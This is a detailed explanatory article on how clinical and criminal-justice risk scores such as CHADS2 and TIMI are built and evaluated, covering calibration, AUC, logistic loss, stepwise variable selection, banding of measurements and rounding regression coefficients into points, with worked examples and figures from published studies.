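# Risk scores built ad hoc in medicine and criminal justice: why they carry no performance guarantee, and what that costs

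## What a risk score is and how its quality is measured

A risk score adds up a few whole-number points to estimate the chance that something will happen to a person. Doctors use risk scores to judge how likely a patient is to die in intensive care or have a heart attack, and courts and parole boards use them to judge how likely a person is to reoffend. CHADS2, a score short enough to fit on a card, estimates the yearly stroke risk of people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to blood clots.

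| Characteristic | Points |
|---|---|
| Congestive heart failure | 1 |
| Hypertension (high blood pressure) | 1 |
| Age 75 or over | 1 |
| Diabetes | 1 |
| Earlier stroke or transient ischaemic attack (a "mini-stroke") | 2 |

| Total | Stated risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% |
| 1 | 2.8% |
| 2 | 4.0% |
| 3 | 5.9% |
| 4 | 8.5% |
| 5 | 12.5% |
| 6 | 18.2% |

A 78-year-old patient with hypertension and diabetes scores 3 points, one for age and one for each condition, and the stated risk is 5.9%. UC San Diego Health's *Stroke Risk Assessment (CHADS2, CHA2DS2-VASc)* recommends an oral anticoagulant, a drug that prevents clots, at 2 points or more, together with a check of the patient's bleeding risk. The score therefore directly affects whether this patient takes a drug with serious side effects.

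The 5.9% comes from *Validation of clinical classification schemes for predicting stroke* (Gage, Waterman, Shannon and colleagues, 2001), which followed 1,733 Medicare patients aged 65 to 95 who had left hospital without a prescription for the anticoagulant warfarin. They had 94 strokes in 2,121 patient-years. The figure is a rate of 5.9 strokes per 100 patient-years without anti-clotting treatment, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.6 to 7.3. If the rate stays constant, the chance of a stroke within one year is about 5.7%, so reading the rate as a yearly risk introduces little error. At 6 points the interval runs from 10.5 to 27.4, so the single number on the card looks much more precise than the evidence supports.

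### From points to a probability

Every score of this kind has the same form. Write $x_j$ for the characteristics, usually 1 if present and 0 if absent, and $\lambda_j$ for the points. The total is

$$s = \lambda_1 x_1 + \lambda_2 x_2 + \dots + \lambda_d x_d .$$

Developers turn the total into a probability in one of two ways. They can tabulate how often the event happened among people with the same or a similar total, or they can fit a curve. CHADS2 has a table, but its figures probably come from a fitted curve. The rates rise by almost exactly the same factor (a little under 1.5) with each point, and raw frequencies from 94 strokes would hardly be so regular.

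The alternative is the logistic function, which also underlies logistic regression:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\lambda_0 + s)}}$$

Here $\lambda_0$, the intercept, is a constant that sets the risk of someone with no points. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2019) includes a card of this kind for rearrest within three years of leaving prison. The card adds one point each for two or more prior arrests, five or more prior arrests, a prior arrest under a local ordinance, and release between the ages of 18 and 24, and subtracts one for release at 40 or later. Someone released at 22 with three prior arrests, none under a local ordinance, has 2 points. The printed risks imply an intercept of −1, so the stated risk is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73.1%.

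Each additional point multiplies the odds by $e$, about 2.7. If the intercept is a whole number, the score can therefore produce only certain risks, such as 11.9%, 26.9%, 50.0%, 73.1% and 88.1%. It cannot give the correct risk for a person whose true risk is 60%.

### Calibration

A score is calibrated if its stated risks agree with what happens: of the people with a stated risk of 20%, about 20% have the event. To check this, take everyone with the same total $s$ and compute the observed risk, where $y_i = +1$ means that person $i$ had the event and $n_s$ is the number of people with that total:

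$$\bar{p}_s = \frac{1}{n_s}\sum_{i:\,s_i = s} \mathbb{1}[y_i = +1]$$

(The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if it does not.) A reliability diagram plots the stated risk at each total on the horizontal axis against the observed risk on the vertical one. For a perfectly calibrated score, all the points lie on the diagonal. The calibration error, CAL for short, boils the diagram down to one number, the average gap over all $n$ people:

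$$\text{CAL} = \sum_{s} \frac{n_s}{n}\,\lvert r_s - \bar{p}_s \rvert$$

Here $r_s$ is the stated risk at total $s$, and each gap counts in proportion to the number of people with that total.

Suppose an invented score with three possible totals gives these results for 20 people:

| Total | People | Stated risk | Events | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| 1 | 5 | 30% | 2 | 40% |
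| 2 | 5 | 60% | 4 | 80% |

Ten people have a gap of zero, five have a gap of 10 percentage points, and five have a gap of 20. CAL is (10 × 0 + 5 × 10 + 5 × 20) / 20, or 7.5 percentage points.

The average does not show where the errors are or whether the predictions are too high or too low. In this example, the score understates risk for the people at highest risk, but CAL would be the same if it overstated their risk by as much. In reliability diagrams, Ustun and Rudin found faults that a single number conveys badly. One score for predicting high income gave only risks between 20% and 60%. In a score for spam e-mail, the observed risk did not rise steadily with the predicted risk. Small groups also add noise. If five people share a total score, one event more or less changes the observed risk by 20 percentage points.

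### Ranking and logistic loss

Rank accuracy is a separate matter. The AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which medical papers often report as the c statistic) is the chance that a randomly chosen person who has the event scores higher than a randomly chosen person who does not. With $n^+$ people who have the event and $n^-$ who do not, there are $n^+ n^-$ pairs of one person from each group. If the person with the event has the higher total in $C$ of those pairs, and the two totals are equal in $T$ of them, then

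$$\text{AUC} = \frac{C + \tfrac{1}{2}T}{n^+ n^-}$$

A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The second term counts a tie as half a success. Ustun and Rudin omit this term from their printed formula, but they report a value of 0.5 for a score that never varies, which is correct only if the term is included.

In the invented example, 7 people have the event and 13 do not, which makes 91 pairs. The score orders 66 pairs correctly, ties 19 and orders 6 incorrectly, so its AUC is (66 + 9.5) / 91, or 0.83. CHADS2 had an AUC of 0.82 among the Medicare patients, compared with 0.68 and 0.74 for the two older schemes that Gage and colleagues combined to make it.

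Logistic loss is the penalty that logistic regression minimises. Let $q_i$ be the probability that the score gave to whatever in fact happened to person $i$: the stated risk if the event occurred, and one minus the stated risk if it did not. Then

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln q_i$$

For a score that uses the logistic function, this equals the average of $\ln(1 + e^{-y_i(\lambda_0 + s_i)})$, with $y_i = -1$ for people without the event. Confident mistakes are penalized heavily. For a predicted risk of 10%, the penalty is 2.30 if the event happens and 0.11 if it doesn't. The 20 people in the example have an average loss of 0.484. That number means little alone but is useful for comparing scores on the same data.

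Unlike CAL and AUC, logistic loss responds to errors in both calibration and ranking, so methods for fitting scores tend to minimise it. In Ustun and Rudin's experiments, the models with low loss also had good calibration.

### How the measures come apart

AUC depends only on the order of the totals, so no change to a card's risk column affects it. The following table uses the same 20 people and outcomes in every row. Only the stated risks change, except in the last row, where everyone also has the same total.

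| Stated risk at totals 0, 1 and 2 | CAL | AUC | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 30%, 60% (as above) | 7.5% | 0.83 | 0.484 |
| 10%, 40%, 80% (equal to observed) | 0% | 0.83 | 0.456 |
| 2%, 80%, 98% (overconfident) | 18.5% | 0.83 | 0.668 |
| 35% for everyone | 0% | 0.50 | 0.647 |

The overconfident version ranks people as well as the perfectly calibrated one. By logistic loss it is worse than giving everybody the same number.

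Something similar happens with real records. Ustun and Rudin compared ways of building a score with at most five characteristics from data on 22,530 released prisoners, 59% of whom were arrested again. A score with unit weights (one point per factor, whatever its strength) had an AUC of 0.698, and the score from their own optimisation method had 0.699. The calibration error was 21.8% for the unit-weight score and 2.4% for the optimised one. These figures are averages over five rounds in which the researchers fitted each score on four fifths of the records and tested it on the rest. The unit-weight score was an automated stand-in for common practice, without the corrections that a human developer might have made, so 21.8% is not an estimate of the error in any score that courts use. Still, a developer who checks only the AUC can miss an error of that size.

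The last row of the table also has a real counterpart. On a dataset of 41,188 telemarketing calls, of which 11.3% led the client to open a bank account, plain rounding turned every coefficient (the weight that the regression gives to a characteristic) into zero. This left only an intercept of −2, which gave every client the same predicted risk of 11.9%. CAL on the training data was 0.7%, the lowest of all the methods compared, but the AUC was 0.500 because the score could not distinguish between clients. For this reason, Ustun and Rudin report AUC beside CAL and choose among candidate models by AUC, even though they regard calibration as the main aim of a risk score.

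A low CAL is easy to achieve when the event is rare, because giving everyone the same score, close to the overall frequency, is enough. Readers of a risk score's validation study should look for both numbers, and preferably the reliability diagram too.

### Why people want points

Logistic regression already yields a formula with decimal coefficients. On the data used to fit it, an unrestricted formula never has a higher logistic loss than a points version with the same characteristics, because the points are themselves one possible set of coefficients. A points version is therefore somewhat less accurate, at least on those data, and people accept this for practical reasons.

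One reason to use whole-number points is that people can add them by hand. Ustun and Rudin quote the developers of a chest-pain score, who granted that points are less precise than the regression formula but called them "easier to apply by memory and usable without electronic assistance". That argument is weaker when there is a computer at the bedside. Points also make a score transparent, which matters with or without a computer. A doctor can see at a glance that an earlier stroke counts twice as much as diabetes, and what the total would be if one answer changed. This is harder to see in a decimal model from Ustun and Rudin's work on seizures, which starts at −2.35 and adds 0.91 for certain brain-wave patterns, 0.03 for an earlier seizure and 0.61 times the frequency of one pattern.

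Visible weights also make it easier to override a score sensibly. A doctor who knows that CHADS2 does not include some unusual feature of the patient can allow for it without counting it twice.

In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a parole table that counted favourable and unfavourable factors for men in Illinois prisons, and criminal justice agencies still build scores in much the same way.

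### The missing guarantee

Developers build many risk scores with an ad hoc pipeline, which combines separate statistical steps, rules of thumb and human choices for one particular score. No single objective governs all of these parts. Ustun and Rudin write that such approaches "do not produce risk scores with performance guarantees" and may therefore lead to the use of scores with poor calibration or ranking. Building a custom pipeline also slows development and hinders later analyses that would help people decide whether to deploy the score.

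The claim about delay appears in the 2016 preprint of *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin) but not in the 2019 journal article. That an ad hoc pipeline offers no guarantee follows almost from logic alone, because no step in it computes how much better another score could have done. The claim about delay needs empirical evidence, and the preprint cites only one example, a sentencing score in Pennsylvania.

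A score without a performance guarantee may still be a good one. CHADS2, whose points came from expert judgement, outperformed both of its predecessors on the Medicare data. However, its AUC of 0.82 does not show whether a different five-item score would have reached 0.83 or 0.90. This uncertainty is more troublesome when a score performs badly, because its developers cannot tell whether a rule of thumb was the cause or whether their requirements, such as a limit of four items, ruled out anything better.

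"Guarantee" can mean different things. It can mean a proof that no other score within the same limits on items and points has a lower logistic loss on the data at hand. Some methods can provide such a proof, called a certificate of optimality.

A hospital or a court cares more about how well a score predicts for new people from the same population than how well it fits old records, and the best fit does not ensure good predictions. Scores with few items and small points have limited ability to fit chance patterns in a sample, so they tend to perform similarly on old and new data. Ustun and Rudin's rearrest score had an AUC of 0.701 on the data used to fit it and 0.699 on records held back for testing. This result comes from one dataset, and a proof that performance will be similar on new people would require assumptions about how the records were sampled.

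It is even harder to guarantee how a score will perform in another population. Gage and colleagues studied Medicare beneficiaries aged 65 or older from seven American states. Their records cannot establish whether 3 points also mean 5.9% for patients in another country, or for patients decades later, when doctors treat high blood pressure differently. Only follow-up data from the new patients can establish that.

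## Choosing and cutting the variables one step at a time

Elliott Antman and colleagues published the TIMI score for unstable angina in 2000 and described each step they took to build it, so we can examine where a procedure of this kind goes wrong. The score is named after their research group, Thrombolysis in Myocardial Infarction. It applies to people with unstable angina (chest pain that comes on at rest because too little blood reaches the heart) or with one type of heart attack. It estimates the chance that within 14 days they will die, have a heart attack or need an urgent procedure to restore blood flow.

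The patients came from two trials, TIMI 11B and ESSENCE, which together enrolled 7,081 people and compared ordinary heparin with enoxaparin, another anticoagulant. The developers built the score on the heparin patients in TIMI 11B, according to the *Critical Review Form* from Washington University's emergency medicine department. The Scientist's *Choosing hearts to treat* gives their number as 1,957. Of these, 16.7%, or about 327 people, had the event.

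Ustun and Rudin quote the procedure from the original paper. In outline, the developers

1. turned 12 characteristics of the patients into yes-or-no factors;
2. tested each factor alone in a logistic regression and kept those with a p-value below .20 (the p-value is the chance of seeing an association at least this strong if the factor really had none);
3. put the remaining factors into one regression and removed weak ones step by step until all had p-values below .05, a method known as backward elimination;
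4. gave one point for each factor still standing and recorded how often the event happened at each total.

Seven factors remained: age of 65 or over, three or more risk factors for coronary disease, a known coronary artery narrowing of at least 50%, aspirin use in the past week, two or more episodes of angina in the past day, raised cardiac markers in the blood, and a shift of at least 0.5 mm in the ST segment of the electrocardiogram. Doctors prescribe aspirin to prevent heart attacks, but taking it adds a point to the score, presumably because people who take it already have heart disease. In MSD Manuals' *Risk of Adverse Events at 14 Days in Unstable Angina or NSTEMI*, the observed risk rises from 4.7% at 0 or 1 point to 40.9% at 6 or 7.

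The score had a modest AUC of 0.65 on the patients used to build it, and the four steps give no way to tell whether a better choice among the 12 candidate variables would have raised it. Ustun and Rudin list eight faults in the pipeline. Six concern the choice of items and patients, and some of these are more serious than others.

### Screening factors one at a time

One complaint is that the developers made their decisions in sequence. In step 2 they looked at each factor alone, but a factor that looks useless alone can still matter. In an invented example of 1,000 people, half have factor B. Factor A is present in 25% of the people with B and 75% of the people without it.

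| Group | People | True risk | Risk stated by a score with A only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither factor | 125 | 10% | 17.5% |
| B only | 375 | 20% | 17.5% |
| A only | 375 | 30% | 32.5% |
| Both | 125 | 40% | 32.5% |

B doubles the risk of people without A, from 10% to 20%. But the average risk among people with B is (375 × 20% + 125 × 40%) / 500, or 25%, and among people without B it is (125 × 10% + 375 × 30%) / 500, which is also 25%. The two effects cancel because B tends to occur in people who lack A, the stronger factor. A developer who screens variables one at a time at p < .20 will therefore discard B four times in five, however many records there are.

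A score with both factors would have an AUC of 0.625, compared with 0.600 for a score with A alone. Both have zero calibration error, because the A-only score assigns each of its two groups exactly that group's average risk. A calibration check would therefore not reveal the problem, although the A-only score assigns a risk of 17.5% to 125 people whose true risk is 10%.

The remedy is to skip the screen and put all the candidates into one regression. With 2,000 records, a regression that includes both A and B would almost always give B a p-value below .05. The TIMI developers had about 27 events for each of their 12 candidates, more than enough by the usual standards to include all 12 in one regression.

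Still, .20 is a loose threshold, and a factor fails it only if the masking is nearly complete. If A were present in 40% of the people with B and 60% of those without, the risk would be 28% with B and 22% without it, and B would nearly always pass the screen with 2,000 records. The example proves that screening can lose a useful factor, but only a new analysis of the TIMI patients' records could show whether the developers lost one.

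### Thresholds and objectives

Ustun and Rudin also object that the developers set the .20 threshold without validating it. The developers could have tried several thresholds on part of the data and compared the resulting scores on the rest. The choice matters because, of 12 factors unrelated to the event, an average of 2.4 will have p-values below .20, and 0.6 will have p-values below .05.

A fixed threshold can also exclude real risk factors, because a p-value depends on both the strength of a factor and the number of people who have it. Suppose that 3% of the TIMI patients, or 59 people, had another condition that raised their risk from 16.4% to 25%. The typical p-value would be about .08, so the factor would pass the screen but be dropped during elimination. With ten times as many patients, the same factor would easily pass both tests.

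The complaints about objectives are weaker. Ustun and Rudin correctly point out that no step aims to minimise calibration error, but their own method doesn't either. It minimises logistic loss plus a small penalty for each item.

They add that backward elimination typically optimises the AIC or BIC, two criteria that charge a model for each item it includes, and that this conflicts with fitting the final model by logistic loss. The TIMI developers used p < .05 instead. With a likelihood-ratio test, that rule removes an item whenever doing so lowers the quantity

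$$2n \times \text{loss} + 3.84 \times (\text{number of items}),$$

where $n$ is the number of patients and 3.84 is the value that the test statistic must exceed for p to fall below .05. Divide by $2n$ and the result is logistic loss plus a charge of about 0.001 per item. Ustun and Rudin's objective has the same form. Their charge is far smaller, 0.00000001, and in their experiments a cap on the number of items does most of the work. The more serious change of objective comes in TIMI's last step, where every fitted weight gives way to a single point.

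### Elimination that misses the best set

Twelve candidate factors can form 4,096 sets. Backward elimination starts with all 12, tests at most 78 removals, and never restores a factor it has removed. Suppose factor C closely tracks the combination of A and B. In a regression with all three, C adds almost nothing, so backward elimination removes it first. If the developers then want a score with a single factor, they have to choose between A and B, even though C would have been the best choice.

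With 12 candidates this is easy to avoid, since a computer can now fit all 4,096 regressions quickly. It gets harder as the list grows. The rearrest data had 48 candidates, which allow 1.7 million sets of five, and each set still needs points assigned to its variables. But the set that best fits old records may do so by chance, and the second-best set may predict just as well for new people.

Ustun and Rudin's experiments on six public datasets partly show how much working step by step affects accuracy. They compared their own method, which chooses items and points jointly, with others, including a careful step-by-step procedure that fitted a large pool of regressions, rounded the coefficients, adjusted the points and then picked the best result. Both could use at most five items. The table gives averages on records held back from fitting.

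| Event predicted | AUC, step by step | AUC, joint | CAL, step by step | CAL, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client opens a bank account | 0.760 | 0.760 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| High income | 0.854 | 0.854 | 3.1% | 2.6% |
| Breast mass is malignant | 0.841 | 0.843 | 7.1% | 5.0% |
| Mushroom is poisonous | 0.986 | 0.989 | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| Rearrest | 0.676 | 0.699 | 1.4% | 2.4% |
| E-mail is spam | 0.913 | 0.928 | 16.3% | 11.7% |

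On four datasets the AUC was the same or nearly the same, and the largest gain from joint fitting was 0.023. Joint fitting improved calibration on four datasets, left it unchanged on one and worsened it on one. These differences reflect rounding as well as the choice of items, and the step-by-step method was more careful than those most developers use. The results suggest that a good step-by-step method often comes close to the best available score and sometimes falls noticeably short.

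*TIMI Risk Score for ST-Elevation Myocardial Infarction* (2000) supports the same conclusion with a second TIMI score, which predicts death within 30 days of a more severe type of heart attack. The score's developers used data from 14,114 patients and weighted each item by its odds ratio from a regression. The score had an AUC of 0.779, against 0.784 for the full regression model, so simplification reduced ranking accuracy very little. But comparing the score with the regression would not reveal a useful factor that the regression had missed.

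### The patients left out of the fitting

The last of Ustun and Rudin's six complaints is that the developers did not use all the available data, because they worked out the points and risks on a "test cohort" that could have improved the fit. Ustun and Rudin appear to have misread the term. In machine learning, researchers withhold test data from fitting. In the TIMI study, however, as The Scientist reports it, the developers built the score on the test cohort of 1,957 heparin patients and held back the other 5,124 patients.

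The developers still left 72% of the patients out of the fitting, which is open to criticism, but there is a good case for it. They could check the score on people who had not influenced it, some of them on a different drug and some in a different trial. Enoxaparin may also have changed the risk, so including patients who received it in the fitting would have complicated the model.

The split probably did little harm too. More patients would have made the regression coefficients more precise, but the developers replaced each coefficient with a single point. The extra records would have helped most in choosing the items and estimating the risks at the extreme scores, which few patients had. Only 4.3% of the 1,957 patients, about 84 people, scored 0 or 1.

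Cross-validation would have let the TIMI developers fit the final score on all the records and still estimate its performance from repeated rounds of fitting and testing, as Ustun and Rudin did with the rearrest data. Neither approach tests the score on patients outside the trials. In a later study of emergency patients with chest pain, which Washington University cites, 59% scored 0 or 1. The TIMI developers had no data on this very different population.

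### Cutting measurements into bands

Before running any of the tests, the developers reduced six of the seven TIMI items from measurements or counts to yes-or-no variables. Only the seventh, aspirin use, was yes-or-no to begin with. Ustun and Rudin's list of faults doesn't include this step. Under the age cutoff, a 64-year-old gets no point and a 65-year-old gets one, although their risks are almost the same. A 90-year-old also gets one point, although their risk probably differs a lot from the 65-year-old's.

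Collins, Ogundimu and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the impact of different approaches for handling continuous predictors*, measured how much such cuts worsen predictions. They used British general-practice records to predict hip fracture and cardiovascular disease over ten years. They drew 200 samples from the records of English practices, built models on each sample, treating the measurements in different ways, and tested the models on Scottish patients (61,563 women for hip fracture, 110,934 men and women for cardiovascular disease). The table shows the average c-index, a version of the AUC for data with varying lengths of follow-up, for samples with 2,000 events.

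| Treatment of the measurements | Hip fracture | Cardiovascular disease |
|---|---|---|
| Kept continuous | 0.888 | 0.814 |
| Age in 5-year bands | 0.885 | 0.811 |
| Age in 10-year bands | 0.874 | 0.805 |
| All in three equal groups | 0.839 | 0.788 |
| All cut in two at the median | 0.786 | 0.760 |
| All cut in two at the "optimal" point | 0.772 | 0.774 |

Cutting every continuous variable at the median lowered the figure by 0.10 for hip fracture and 0.05 for cardiovascular disease. Nearly all of the hip fracture loss came from age, since cutting age alone brought the figure down to 0.798. Five-year age bands lowered it by only 0.003. A score can therefore use whole-number points without crude cuts. Collins and colleagues recommend keeping measurements continuous while building the model, then converting it to a points system.

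The "optimal" cut is the one that separates the two groups most sharply in the developer's data. For hip fracture, it did worse than cutting at the median. It was also misleading in small samples: with 25 events, the hip fracture models had a c-index of 0.857 on the data used to build them but 0.763 on the Scottish patients.

Collins and colleagues also expressed the losses as numbers of cases. At cardiovascular risk thresholds between 9% and 20%, models that kept the measurements continuous found 5 to 10 more cases per 1,000 people than models that split them at the median, after a deduction for false alarms.

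These results do not apply to every score. The TIMI developers tried other age cut-offs and five-year steps, and according to Washington University, neither changed the model's predictive power. This is probably because age is only one of seven fairly weak items in TIMI, whereas it dominates the risk of hip fracture. Dividing a measurement into categories loses more accuracy when the prediction depends heavily on that measurement.

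Crude cuts are still very common. Ma, Dhiman and colleagues (2023), in *Poor handling of continuous predictors in clinical prediction models using logistic regression*, examined 118 studies from July 2020. In 67 of them (57%), the researchers had put at least one measurement into bands. Of those 67 studies, 40 used only two bands and 56 gave no reason for their choice of bands. The typical study was also much smaller than TIMI, with a median of four events for each quantity the model had to estimate. Ma and colleagues did not count single-variable screening or backward elimination, so we can't tell from their review how many developers still use those methods.

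Newer evidence suggests that habits have changed little. *Risk of bias in machine learning and statistical models*, a December 2025 review of models that predict height or weight in fetal and paediatric medicine, found that developers had mishandled predictors in more than two thirds of the models and that they favoured banding. PROBAST, a checklist for judging prediction studies, already included the question "Were continuous and categorical predictors handled appropriately?" Its successor, PROBAST+AI, has 16 questions on how developers built a model and 18 on how they evaluated it, as *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes* explains. Reviewers usually apply such checklists after publication, when the developers have already made the cuts.

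### Banding against rounding

Developers who want a simple scorecard both cut variables and round the weights. In a 2026 study from Serbia, *Development and Temporal Evaluation of a Tiered Clinical–Ultrasound Prediction Model*, Basta Nikolić, Vasin and colleagues measured the loss from each step separately. They studied 4,800 hospital visits by 4,320 women with acute pelvic pain, all of whom had an ultrasound scan. Their models predicted which women had a condition, such as appendicitis or an ectopic pregnancy, that required treatment or specialised inpatient care within 72 hours. They built the models on 3,360 visits from 2013 to 2019 and tested them on 1,440 visits from 2020 to 2022 by women who were not in the first group. In the later period, 18% of visits involved an urgent condition.

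The full model combined symptoms, laboratory results and ultrasound findings. To simplify it, the researchers split each of five measurements into two ranges: age at 50 years, temperature at 38 °C, and two blood tests and the shock index (heart rate divided by blood pressure) at similarly round values. They then refitted the model, divided the coefficients by 0.40 and rounded the results to whole points.

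| Version | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements kept continuous | 0.845 | 0.104 |
| Measurements cut in two | 0.788 | 0.115 |
| Cut in two, then rounded to points | 0.785 | 0.118 |

Cutting accounted for 0.057 of the 0.060 loss in AUC, or 95%. Rounding accounted for a larger share of the loss in the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated risk and what happened (1 for an event, 0 for none). Its share was 0.003 of 0.014, or about a fifth. A small effect on ranking can therefore accompany a somewhat larger effect on the stated risks. These results come from one hospital and one set of rather crude cuts, but the loss from cutting is close to what Collins and colleagues found for cardiovascular disease.

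The loss had practical consequences. The researchers wanted a rule for identifying low-risk women that would catch at least 95% of urgent cases in the development data. With whole points, only a threshold of −1, the lowest possible score, met this target. It labelled 42 of the 1,440 later visits (2.9%) as low risk, and one of those was urgent. A woman could score −1 only if the scan showed thickening of the wall of a fallopian tube, the one item with a negative weight, and she had none of the findings that added points. A woman with normal findings scored 0 and did not qualify as low risk.

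The continuous model, with a threshold chosen by the same criterion, labelled 40.9% of visits as low risk and missed 17 urgent cases. Raising the card's threshold to 1 point makes the comparison fairer. The card would then have labelled 28.6% of visits as low risk and missed 23 urgent cases, so it would have spared fewer women further urgent assessment than the continuous model and missed more who needed it.

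The points were also unstable. Basta Nikolić and colleagues repeated the whole procedure on 800 bootstrap resamples, new datasets drawn at random, with replacement, from the original patients. They obtained 798 different cards, and only one matched the original. The sample had 48 events for each quantity in the model, which is not small by the standards of the field.

Much of the instability came from one item, an extra point for a positive pregnancy test together with complex fluid in the pelvis. Its coefficient was 0.264, and anything below 0.20 would have rounded to zero, so its points changed in 58.5% of the resamples. Removing the item barely changed the AUC of the continuous model (0.844), and the original card reappeared in 212 of the 800 resamples. Changing the divisor from 0.40 did not solve the problem, since 0.30 produced 785 different cards and 0.50 produced 799.

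Different cards can give broadly similar predictions. The median difference between a woman's original predicted risk and a resampled one was 3.4 percentage points. But a doctor who uses the points to judge how much each finding matters could draw quite different conclusions from another sample of the same patients.

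## Turning coefficients into whole-number points

In the pelvic pain study, rounding the coefficients did little harm to ranking once the researchers had cut the measurements in two. Rounding can do much more damage than that, depending largely on what the developers multiply the coefficients by beforehand. Most methods follow the same formula:

$$\lambda_j = \text{round}(\gamma\,\beta_j)$$

Here $\beta_j$ is the coefficient of factor $j$, $\lambda_j$ is the number of points the factor gets, and $\gamma$ is a multiplier applied to every factor. Unit weights are the exception because they don't depend on the size of the coefficient.

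Take an invented regression with an intercept of −2 and four yes-or-no factors, A to D. Four common methods turn it into these cards:

| Method | A | B | C | D | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original regression | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 1.30 | −2 |
| Plain rounding | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Rescaled to a maximum of 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | −8 |
| Division by the smallest | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | −5 |
| Unit weights | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 |

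If the developers put the totals straight into the logistic function, the cards give these risks:

| Factors present | Original | Plain | Rescaled | Smallest | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9% | 11.9% | 0.03% | 0.7% | 11.9% |
| A and B | 24.0% | 11.9% | 1.8% | 4.7% | 50.0% |
| C only | 25.0% | 26.9% | 0.7% | 4.7% | 26.9% |
| C and D | 55.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| All four | 74.1% | 50.0% | 98.2% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

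### Plain rounding

Plain rounding uses a multiplier of 1, so each coefficient rounds to the nearest whole number. Any coefficient below 0.5 becomes zero, and its factor disappears from the card. In the example, this happens to A and B. A person with both has a risk of 24%, but the card assigns them 12%, the same as someone with no factors.

A coefficient of 0.5 corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.65, and many genuine risk factors are weaker than that. Nikolić, Ninković and colleagues (2026), in *Development and temporal validation of a clinical prediction score*, fitted a regression with 12 factors to predict blood clots in the leg veins after surgery for a broken hip. Five of the 12 had coefficients between 0.40 and 0.48, all with p-values below .01. Plain rounding would have deleted all five. (The researchers used a different method, described below.)

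Rounding also hides differences between the factors that keep points. In the example, C and D get one point each, although D is considerably stronger. Rounding the intercept shifts everyone's predicted risk. If it goes from −2.45 to −2, the predicted risk of a person with no factors rises from 7.9% to 11.9%.

Plain rounding has the advantage of keeping the regression's scale. One point still means roughly the same as a coefficient of 1, so the total can go into the logistic function without conversion.

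### Rescaled rounding

To save the weak factors, developers often multiply all the coefficients by a constant before rounding. Ustun and Rudin tested a version that makes the largest coefficient equal to 5:

$$\gamma = \frac{5}{\max_j \lvert\beta_j\rvert}$$

In the example, $\gamma$ is 5/1.3, or 3.85. A factor now gets zero points only if its coefficient is less than a tenth of the largest one. The points 2, 2, 3 and 5 follow the original coefficients fairly well, but they reverse the order of one pair of risks. A and B together score 4 and C alone scores 3, although the regression gives C alone a slightly higher risk (25.0% against 24.0%).

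The stated risks are far worse than the ranking. The risk for a person with all four factors rises from 74% to 98%, and the risk for a person with none falls from 12% to 0.03%, because every total, including the intercept, is now about 3.85 times too large for the logistic function.

Ranking does not register this error. Let $t_i = \lambda_0 + s_i$ be person $i$'s total with the intercept included. For any positive $\gamma$, $\gamma t_i$ is greater than $\gamma t_k$ exactly when $t_i$ is greater than $t_k$, so multiplication leaves the AUC unchanged. Logistic loss does change, because it becomes the average of

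$$\ln\left(1 + e^{-\gamma\, y_i t_i}\right).$$

Among people with all four factors, 74.1% have the event. Predicting a 74.1% risk for them gives an average log loss of 0.57 per person, while predicting 98.2% gives 1.05. Even predicting 50% would be better than predicting 98.2%, with a loss of 0.69.

The remedy is to divide by the multiplier again when computing the risk:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\lambda_0 + s)/\gamma}}$$

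The person with all four factors then gets 73.9%, and the person with A and B gets 26.1%. The remaining error comes from rounding and is at most $0.5/\gamma$ per item on the scale of the original coefficients, or 0.13 here. A larger multiplier reduces this error but gives people bigger numbers to add. SAPS II, a 1993 score for the risk of death in intensive care, uses a multiplier of 10, which keeps the error to at most 0.05 per item.

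A recent score shows that rescaling can work well. In *Development and external validation of a risk prediction score (DASHI)*, Lee, Koshiaris and colleagues (2025) predicted heart attacks, strokes and related events in the 28 days after a respiratory infection. They used the records of 3.8 million British patients, 11,996 of whom had an event. They set the scale so that 2 points equal the extra risk of being 20 years older, then rounded the other coefficients to the nearest point.

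Rounding removed influenza and the distinctions between light and heavy smokers from the score, because each was worth less than half a point. It also gave diabetes, heart failure and a lower respiratory infection one point each, although their odds ratios were 1.49, 1.92 and 2.59. Yet in 2.6 million other patients, the score had an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.86 for the regression. Both overestimated risk by a similar amount, with 85 events occurring for every 100 the score predicted and 83 for every 100 the regression predicted.

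The score stayed calibrated because Lee and colleagues worked out a probability for each total instead of treating the points as coefficients. Their stated risks run from 0.04% at 0 points to 35.6% at 11, so each point multiplies the odds by about 1.9. If they had put the raw points into the logistic function, each point would have multiplied the odds by 2.7, and the stated risk at 11 points would have been about 96%.

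### Division by the smallest coefficient

Many medical researchers choose the multiplier from the other end of the list and make the weakest factor worth one point:

$$\lambda_j = \text{round}\left(\frac{\beta_j}{\min_k \lvert\beta_k\rvert}\right)$$

No factor can disappear under this rule. Yamauchi, Fornadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development of BK polyomavirus-associated nephropathy risk prediction in kidney transplant recipients*, used it to predict a viral infection that can destroy a transplanted kidney. Their regression kept three factors:

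| Factor | Coefficient | Divided by 0.635 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age over 50 | 0.635 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Male sex | 0.754 | 1.19 | 1 |
| Earlier kidney transplant | 1.080 | 1.70 | 2 |

Converting the coefficients to whole-number points lowered the AUC only from 0.66 to 0.65, but 0.66 was already low. On the card, a man over 50 and a younger woman with a previous transplant both score 2 points, although the regression estimates their risks at about 19% and 15%.

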